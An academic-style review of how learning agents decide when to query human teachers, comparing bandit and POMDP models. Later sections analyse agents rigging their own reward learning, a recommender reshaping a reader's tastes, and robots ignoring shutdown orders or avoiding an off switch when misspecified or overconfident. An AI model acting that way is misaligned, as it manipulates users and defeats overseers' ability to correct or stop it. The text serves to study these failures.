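In Krueger and colleagues' model, the problem is an ordinary bandit when asking carries no penalty. When the penalty is far larger than the gaps between the arms' average rewards, the problem becomes identifying the best arm with few observations, or not asking at all.

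Bandit theory also provides regret bounds that need no prior, whereas a POMDP policy's performance depends on its starting belief. Suppose the agent has ten steps left and a perfect teacher, and it thinks B is good with probability 0.1 when the correct probability is 0.5. It will not ask, because it expects 5.3 × 9 = 47.7 from asking and 50 from A. It would expect 58.5 from asking if it used the correct probability.

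Advocates of the POMDP model can object that the usual regret measures the wrong thing. With a perfect teacher and four steps left, the best possible agent that doesn't know B's value pulls A every time and earns 20. An oracle that already knew B's value would average 26, so the agent has a regret of 6 even though it acted optimally given what it knew. Freedman and colleagues prefer a benchmark that avoids this problem but is usually too hard to compute.

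### The case for a POMDP

Since a bandit can include a price for questions, the stronger arguments for a POMDP concern sequences of questions and actions with lasting effects.

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) points out that a myopic rule assumes the agent will ask at most one more question, so letting the agent ask again contradicts that assumption. When the agent is gathering information for a single decision, the chance to ask more can raise a question's value but never lower it. So if the myopic rule finds a question worth asking, a perfect planner would also ask something. The myopic agent may still choose the wrong question or stop too soon.

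Supporters of simple rules reply that the error from not planning ahead is often small. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a *greedy* rule, which always asks the question with the largest immediate information gain, achieves at least a constant fraction of the best possible gain. The proof assumes *submodularity*, which means that an answer adds no more to a set of earlier answers than it would to any part of that set. The choice between two flats violates this assumption when answers are valued by how much they improve the decision, because asking about noise becomes useful only after a favourable answer about stairs. The guarantee therefore does not cover the cases where planning helps most.

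Valuing several questions as one package is a remedy that takes less computation than full planning. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) notes that a "single step" in a myopic estimate can contain a fixed number of measurements with no deliberation between them. For the two flats, with a penalty of 0.02 per question, a package of both questions is worth 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66. The full plan, which skips the noise question if the client minds stairs, is worth 0.67, and deciding immediately is worth 0.60. The package gives most of the benefit of the full plan, provided the designer can guess which questions belong together.

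Lasting effects of actions are harder for a bandit model to handle. One can treat each sequence of actions as a single arm, but with ten actions and five steps there are 100,000 arms, and a sequence fixed in advance cannot respond to a teacher's answer received partway through.

The best remaining argument for a bandit model is that POMDPs are hard to solve. A POMDP's advantage depends on solving it exactly, which is usually infeasible, and an approximate solution may do worse than a simple rule. Boutilier's system sometimes asked pointless questions because its solution was approximate. He also concedes that one could extend the myopic approach to look several questions ahead. He preferred a POMDP partly because the slow computation can happen before the interview. Many researchers who accept the POMDP in principle still use myopic rules. Vendrov and colleagues do so for simplicity, and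 *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) does so because the best sequential policy is very difficult to compute.

### Planners against simple rules

Ding and colleagues compared greedy and multi-step questioning on opinion surveys. In each round, their system chooses a question and asks a fraction of the respondents. A graph neural network fills in everyone else's answers, and a language model predicts how people would answer questions the system never asks. The multi-step planner took the ten questions with the highest greedy scores, simulated three continuations of the survey for each, and asked the question with the best average result. The table shows accuracy after four rounds, averaged over five trials. The "hardest" respondents are the 10% for whom seeing their real answers improves the predictions most.

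| Respondents asked each round | Everyone, greedy | Everyone, planner | Hardest 10%, greedy | Hardest 10%, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8% | 48.5% | 35.6% | 37.2% |
| 30% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 54.5% | 54.7% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that planning does not justify the much greater computation it requires. This is clearly right for overall accuracy, but the planner changed who benefited. With 10% of respondents asked, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 43.9% for the harder half of the population, so it must have fallen from about 55.0% to 53.1% for the easier half.

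This was also a weak test of the greedy rule. The planner could consider only questions that the greedy rule already rated highly, so it could not find one whose value appears only later. Three simulations per question give a noisy estimate, and four rounds leave little to plan. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) uses nearly the same kind of search, with a shortlist of questions and simulated futures in which a greedy rule picks the later questions. It reports that the search can find better long-term strategies but takes more computation.

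In both of these studies, the aim was to learn, and the agent earned nothing while it asked. Schulze and Evans study a problem closer to asking while acting. Their agents receive rewards whether or not they ask to see them, and each request lowers their score. With 30 episodes, the tree-search planner beat the rule that asks on the first N visits in all four of the larger Fork worlds, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. With 50 episodes, the simple rule won in all four, by 1.1 to 2.0 points in three of them and by 10 in the largest.

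Schulze and Evans warn that their test worlds suited the simple rule. Every reward was either 0 or 1, so no action needed far more observations than another, and one value of N worked well everywhere. If some rewards were much noisier than others, a fixed N would waste questions on the predictable ones. They also found that the original planner, BAMCP, struggled in an ordinary learning task with visible rewards. The agent had to explore a long loop before it could benefit, and once the loop exceeded four steps, BAMCP's performance fell until it was no better than a simple learner's. Random simulations rarely carry out the long, careful sequence of actions that makes exploration worthwhile, and BAMCP's failure to ask is therefore one case of this wider problem.

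Planning looks better when the problem has structure that a solver can use. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, study an agent that pays for data labels from teachers who may refuse, make mistakes or charge different prices. They prove that the agent needs to consider only a structured set of beliefs of bounded size, which suits point-based solvers. In five scenarios, each with two datasets, their method matched or improved on three algorithms designed for the same problem.

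None of these studies compares a planner with a myopic rule on a hidden utility bandit, where both learning the utility function and earning utility matter. The main experiments by Freedman and colleagues have no myopic baseline, such as Barnett and colleagues' rule with costs added.

Such a rule would probably do well on the conference problem. If the agent knows what each conference publishes and considers every relevance score from 0 to 10 equally likely, all three conferences have an expected value of 5 per turn. One reliable answer about applications and benchmarks raises the best conference's expected value to about 6.2 per turn. With a thousand turns left, even a myopic agent would ask.

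### Choosing a model for a task

A bandit model is a reasonable choice if the agent's actions don't affect later situations, a single answer is enough to change its decisions, and the penalty for asking a question is known and fixed. If actions have lasting effects, or answers matter only in combination, the agent needs to do some planning. If teachers change how they answer because of what the agent does with their answers, both a bandit and a POMDP with a fixed answer model are wrong.

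Labelling single responses to unrelated prompts meets the conditions for a bandit model. One response does not influence the next prompt, annotators charge a known fee, and waiting for their labels does not use up a turn. A developer can use a budget if the number of labels is fixed, or a price per label if more are always available to buy. Planning might still help the developer choose among annotators who differ in cost and reliability, as in Wray and Zilberstein's problem.

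Recommending items to one user is a less clear case. A bandit is enough if the user's tastes are stable and the system learns from what the user picks. This holds even when the same person keeps returning, because a bandit's hidden state can also persist. Explicit questions complicate this because they can drive the user away. Suppose each request for a rating carries a 2% chance that the user leaves for good, and each future recommendation is worth 5. A request then reduces expected future value by about 10 when 100 recommendations remain and by about 1 when ten remain. A bandit with a fixed penalty per request would get this wrong, though a designer could correct it with a penalty that falls over time. If each request also makes the user more irritable, the agent's actions are changing the state, and the model should include the user's patience.

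A long task with irreversible steps needs a sequential model even if the agent can see its rewards. Suppose the agent in the two-arm problem can use only the first arm it pulls. By an ordinary bandit calculation with ten steps left, trying B first is best and earns an expected 4 + 6.5 × 9 = 62.5. But the agent sees B's reward only after committing to B, when it can no longer switch, so it earns 40 on average. Committing to A yields 50, and asking a perfect teacher first yields 58.5.

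It also matters when the agent can ask and what it can ask about. In Krueger and colleagues' model, the agent can ask only about what it is doing now, which is too late if the step is irreversible. They leave questions about hypothetical actions to future work, and note that keeping a person on call can itself be costly. The rule from Myers and colleagues is a useful compromise because the robot asks about actions before taking them. But a designer should add some lookahead if the teacher may be gone by the time the robot reaches an irreversible step.

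A teacher who adapts to the agent has to be modeled as a player in a game. Boutilier mentions users who hide their preferences in a negotiation. Suppose a seller faces a buyer who values an item at 8 or 3 with equal probability. A seller who doesn't ask does best by charging 8, which earns 4 on average. If the seller asks and believes the answer, every buyer will claim a value of 3, and the seller will earn only 3. A fixed error rate cannot describe these answers, because the buyer would answer truthfully if the price did not depend on the reply.

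Adaptation can also help the agent, as when people in an assistance game teach on purpose. Whether it helps or not, adaptation makes the problem harder. Freedman and colleagues note that assistance games belong to a class of problems, decentralised POMDPs, that is NEXP-complete. The hardest problems in this class provably need more than polynomial time. Computer scientists believe the same is true of ordinary POMDP planning, but they haven't proved it. The NEXP-completeness result describes the worst case for the whole class, and games in which only one player has private information may be easier.

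The problem can still be modeled as a POMDP if the hidden state includes a model of the teacher, along with the teacher's beliefs about the agent. But the teacher may also have beliefs about what the agent believes, and so on, so the designer has to stop at some level. Freedman and colleagues avoid this by assuming a fixed rule for how teachers answer. That simplification is fair for an annotator who labels thousands of examples and never uses the finished system, but riskier for a user who will be affected by the agent's decisions.

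## Wrong models of the teacher and influence over the answers

An agent that assumes a fixed rule for how its teacher answers may assume the wrong rule. The simplest mistake is a wrong β. An agent that assumes the value β̂ divides the teacher's log-odds by β̂ instead of β, so

inferred gap = true gap × β/β̂.

If the agent thinks a teacher's β is twice its real value, it infers gaps half as large as the true ones.

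In the conference example from Freedman and colleagues, ICLR's advantage over ICML is 0.6 times the application-benchmark gap of 3 minus 0.2 times the benchmark-theory gap of 4, or 1. If the agent misjudges every teacher's β by the same factor, its ranking of the conferences stays the same, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of the gaps. The agent may still ask too much or too little, because it weighs the misjudged gaps against unchanged fees.

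An error that affects only one pair can reverse the ranking. Suppose a professor has β = 1 on most pairs but β = 1/3 when comparing applications with benchmarks, and the agent assumes β = 1 for every pair. The professor chooses applications 73% of the time, rather than the 95% that β = 1 would give, so the agent infers a gap of 1 instead of 3. ICLR's advantage becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.2, and the agent recommends ICML. The agent makes this mistake whenever it overestimates β on this pair by a factor of more than 2.25.

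### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a learner that watches a person act and picks the reward parameters that make those actions most probable. They measured the error in the learner's model of the person as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the learner assumes.

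Hong and colleagues first show that, in any task with continuous actions and for any set of demonstrations, a person could behave arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still have reward parameters very far from the inferred ones. The squared error in such a case exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate parameters. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person follows the assumed model, except that under one extreme range of reward functions they are a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one the learner saw. The observation is then overwhelming evidence for the extreme range, but the learner's model leaves out this bias. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions.

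Their second result rules out these abrupt changes by assuming that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with constant c. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average divergence. With plenty of data, this holds because the inferred parameters fit the person's behaviour better than the true ones do under the wrong model, but by no more than the divergence. Strong concavity means that parameters far from the inferred ones would fit much worse, so the true ones cannot be far away.

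The guarantee is weak when answers are nearly unanimous. For a comparison by a teacher with β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the teacher prefers the better item. If P can be as high as 99.9%, c is about 0.001 and the bound is 2,000 times the divergence. Teachers who are right 99% and 99.9% of the time behave almost alike, but the inferred utility gaps are 4.6 and 6.9, respectively.

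Hong and colleagues also tested natural biases in simulation. In three grid worlds, the demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In three versions of the game Lunar Lander, the demonstrator misjudged the engine's power or was still learning to fly. In every case, small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected flights from 10 people, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity, and trained a single policy to imitate them. As the learner's model moved from near-optimal flying towards this policy, the learner estimated the landing pad's position more accurately.

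In that last test, every change to the model brought it closer to the policy that stood in for the people. Researchers trying to improve a model of real people don't know which changes will do that. Hong and colleagues also claim that, under their assumptions, refining the model will steadily improve the learned reward. Their theorem does not prove this, since a smaller divergence lowers the upper limit on the error but not necessarily the error itself.

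*Human irrationality* (2021) found a larger effect from wrong models. It simulated people with several kinds of irrationality and compared a learner that knew the kind with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a distant one is out of view. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one.

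### Options the person never considered

A learner also needs to know what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

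In simulations, robots learned from one demonstration in each of four grid worlds with lava and a goal. The simulations covered 24 cases of each kind of error about the person's options. The kinds differed in whether the person could give the best demonstration and in how the person's real options overlapped with the ones the robot assumed. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot often behaved the same even though its belief was wrong. The worst losses came when the person couldn't give the best demonstration and each set contained options missing from the other. The person's choice could then be the worst of the options the robot assumed, and the robot would learn the opposite of the truth.

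Some of these errors cancel on average. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one, the expected loss is zero, because swapping the two sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. A systematic bias breaks this symmetry. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they walked through lava even when the best route avoided both the lava and the goal. The robot assumed the person had rejected the better route, and it earned 0.67 less reward than a robot that knew the person's real options.

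### People who teach and people who just act

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a *literal* robot, which assumes people do what is best for themselves, with a *pedagogic* robot, which assumes they are trying to teach. Suppose a robot is unsure whether it may walk on the grass, and both answers are equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a teaching person takes the grass as a signal. If it is not allowed, both take the pavement. After seeing someone take the pavement, the literal robot gives "not allowed" a probability of 2/3, while the pedagogic robot becomes certain of it. If the person was not teaching, that certainty is unjustified, and the robot will not ask because it expects to learn nothing from the answer.

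Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one cannot improve the result. A person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't, provided their attempts at teaching help.

They tested this on demonstrations from 60 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person walked through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people were paid only for their own score. Others also earned a bonus for the score of a learner who would see their demonstration. The literal robot identified the reward function significantly more often from people who were teaching than the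 pedagogic robot did from people who were not. Even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, but not significantly.

Milli and Dragan think this is because people vary in how much they teach. They tried letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching, but it made no difference. They also found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences about the reward. This is compatible with the theorem from Hong and colleagues, which bounds the error but doesn't guarantee that a better model reduces it.

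Reading actions literally also has a weakness, because one action by a perfectly rational person can leave the robot unsure of the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this and calls the limit an inference ceiling. Suppose k actions are optimal for the true goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are optimal for a rival goal. A literal robot that starts out undecided between the two goals then ends with a belief of m/(m + k) in the true goal. In the grass example, that is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The paper proposes that the person teach and the robot interpret the action as teaching, but this remedy depends on the assumption that Milli and Dragan found fragile.

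### Whether choosing questions makes the errors worse

The learners in these experiments did not choose what to observe, so the results don't show what happens when an agent with a wrong model also picks its own questions. This would probably make the errors worse, because the agent would use the wrong model to decide what to ask and when to stop.

Suppose the gap between two items is equally likely to be +2 or −2, and the agent stops asking once it is 95% sure which is correct. The teacher has β = 0.2 and answers correctly 60% of the time, but the agent assumes β = 1 and expects 88%. It stops as soon as one item leads by two answers, after about four questions on average. It is then 98% sure but right only 69% of the time. An agent that knew the correct β would wait for a lead of eight, ask about 37 questions on average, and be right 96% of the time. If a designer fixed the number of questions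 at 101, the agent with the wrong β would choose correctly about 98% of the time, because its choice would depend only on which item the majority of answers favored.

The agent's choice of questions can also determine what it believes. The professor whose β is lower when comparing applications with benchmarks is an example. If the agent asks about that pair and about benchmarks against theory, it infers that applications beat benchmarks by 1 and benchmarks beat theory by 4, and it recommends ICML. If it asks about the other two pairs, it infers that applications beat theory by 7 and benchmarks beat theory by 4. This gives the correct gap of 3 between applications and benchmarks, and it recommends ICLR. More answers would not resolve the disagreement. An agent that looks for the most reliable teacher has a similar problem, since it is more likely to pick one whose β it has overestimated.

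Active questioning can also expose a wrong model. If the agent asks about all three pairs and finds gaps of 1, 4 and 7, it can tell that something is wrong, since 1 + 4 is not 7. But an agent that selects questions only by their expected value under its current model has no reason to run such checks. A direct question also specifies the options, so the shopper who is shown both bags of peanuts is less likely to overlook one.

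### An agent that gains by choosing whom to ask

An agent that understands its teachers very well can also go wrong if it can influence what it will "learn". *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent it asks recommends. The banker's reward function gives 10 for success as a banker, while the doctor's gives only 1 for success as a doctor. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother in order to get the reward function that is easier to satisfy.

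It would do so even if asking her incurred a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Asking her is then worse than asking the father under either reward function, so the child gives up reward for certain to choose which function applies.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. Let h be the full history of actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability the process gives to reward function R after that history. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function,

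Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π. A stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which means that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, and that the agent merely finds out about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that losing is rewarded. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour whose win is rewarded, so the average reward function is unchanged. But the program will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose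 is easier than winning.

They trained simulated agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. An ordinary agent took its reward function from the first parent it met and gave each career a probability of 1/2 if it met neither. A *counterfactual* agent instead used the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her. The table shows both agents' scores according to the mother's answer.

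| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked to the mother for an answer it already knew. In the second, it avoided both parents and took the money, because an answer would have committed it to the less rewarding career. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer.

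The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer has to specify in advance what counts as asking and what would have happened otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

### Why a fixed utility function prevents rigging, and what brings it back

A Bayesian agent that learns about a fixed U is uninfluenceable, because U is part of the environment and no question changes it. As shown earlier, the agent's expected posterior equals its prior whatever it asks. Suppose the child treated its parents' answers as evidence about which career suits it. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" in either case, so her answer has a likelihood of 1 under both hypotheses. Asking her would leave the child's belief unchanged and gain it nothing.

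This protection requires the agent to predict answers and learn from them with the same model. Even if that model is wrong about people, the agent has no incentive to steer its own belief. The incentive arises when one part of a system learns how people really respond while another part updates the reward by a fixed formula.

A *framing effect*, in which the way a question is put changes the answer, shows how this can happen. Suppose a user is equally likely to want task A or task B. The wanted task is worth 10 if it is A and 1 if it is B, and an unwanted task is worth 0. The update formula is based on users answering correctly 80% of the time, but in fact they pick whichever task is listed first 70% of the time, regardless of what they want. If the planner has learned this, it expects the agent's belief that the user wants A to average 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 after a question that lists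 A first, and 0.38 after one that lists B first. The agent does A after either answer, so the question is useless. But listing A first raises the agent's estimate of its own reward from 5 to 6.2, so it would accept any penalty below 1.2 for asking. If the update formula included the effect of the order, the belief would stay at 0.5 and the incentive to ask would disappear.

Changing preferences are harder to handle, because a better model of the answers does not remove the incentive to influence the teacher. Suppose a reader enjoys demanding novels, and a program can find ones worth 4 an evening. Thrillers are worth 2 to this reader now, but after ten evenings of them the reader's tastes will change and thrillers will be worth 6. Over 100 evenings, demanding novels yield 400. If the program scores each evening by the reader's tastes at the time, thrillers yield 10 × 2 + 90 × 6 = 560, so it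 will choose thrillers and change the reader's tastes. If it scores every evening by the original tastes, thrillers yield 200 and it will choose demanding novels, but it will also ignore a reader who has changed their mind for good reasons. A POMDP can represent the change by letting U vary as part of the state, but the designer still has to decide which tastes to score by.

### The off-switch argument

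If an agent values answers because it is unsure of U, it might also accept being switched off for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this idea into a formal argument. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The argument has five premises:

1. The robot's aim is to maximise the person's utility. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.
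2. The robot does not know U, and gives positive probability both to U > 0 and to U < 0.
3. The robot's belief about U is correct.
4. The person lets the action go ahead if U is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative.
5. Waiting costs nothing, and the robot cannot learn about U in any other way.

Acting immediately is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is higher than both. Suppose U is +5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 4, because the person prevents the bad outcome. The difference of 2 is the EVOI of the person's decision.

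*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the third premise explicit by having Nature draw U from a probability distribution that both players know, but a real robot has only the distribution its designers gave it.

The fourth premise is too strong for real people. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 4(1 − e) − 2e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off when the robot's belief about U is normally distributed and the person is Boltzmann-rational. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less sure of U and when the person's decisions depend more closely on U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates the person's utilities from their stated preferences. It proves that the robot never disables the switch if the person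 is fully rational. If the person is less rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the fifth premise matters too. A robot that can get the information elsewhere might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

### When the robot is sure

One objection is that the argument depends on uncertainty, which learning removes. As the robot becomes more certain, the value of another answer falls towards zero, and so does the robot's reason to accept correction. In the example, if the probability of −10 falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the robot will override anyone who makes the wrong decision more than about 2% of the time.

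Defenders of the argument can reply that a robot with good reason to be confident should sometimes override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, who should not be given an off switch. This reply applies only when the confidence is justified. The agent with the wrong β was 98% sure when it should have been 69% sure. With the same payoffs of +5 and −10, a robot with this error would defer only to people who err less than about 4% of the time, when it should defer to anyone who errs less than 47% of the time.

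In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Making it less sure than its evidence warranted made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Some lasting uncertainty is justified, however, because people change. If a user's preference between two options has a 1% chance of reversing each day, a robot that is certain today should be only about 77% sure in 30 days, so it will have a reason to ask again.

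Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenges the third premise with an example of a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot maximise 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it takes the risky action anyway because that action looks better for either value. It ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the robot does harm on average whatever orders the person gives.

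Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure. Suppose the reward function is correct, and the robot thinks that the person chooses at random 1% of the time and otherwise gives the right order. An order to stop multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. The robot will obey only if this raises the probability above 1/26, so it will ignore the order if its prior for θ = 1 is below about 1 in 5,000. If the prior is zero, the probability will stay at zero no matter how many orders the person gives.

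*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, takes Carey's result to mean that a robot may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. Carey considers giving the robot a broader prior that includes its designers' possible mistakes, but argues that reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, and that the approximations designers will need can contain errors of their own. Hadfield-Menell concludes in his later thesis that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can go on making mistakes indefinitely. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system that modifies itself could create this gap by dropping concepts, such as consent, that seem irrelevant to its reward, and would then treat corrections about consent as noise.

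Another proposal is to have the robot follow orders for a trial period and keep deferring if its model predicts those orders badly. Carey gives a case in which this check fails. If the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict the person's choices perfectly and then take the bad action.

Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system. In his example, a robot with a hard-coded response to the shutdown order gives the person an expected 0.9, because a working robot takes the safe action and a faulty one shuts down. But if the faulty robot can avoid states where the order can be given, it will, and the expected loss returns. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. Compensating it for exactly the reward it would lose works if avoiding the button is slightly worse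 for the robot, but fails if avoiding it is slightly better. The module therefore also requires a robot that has no incentive to remove or bypass it, even when the reward function and the prior are wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.
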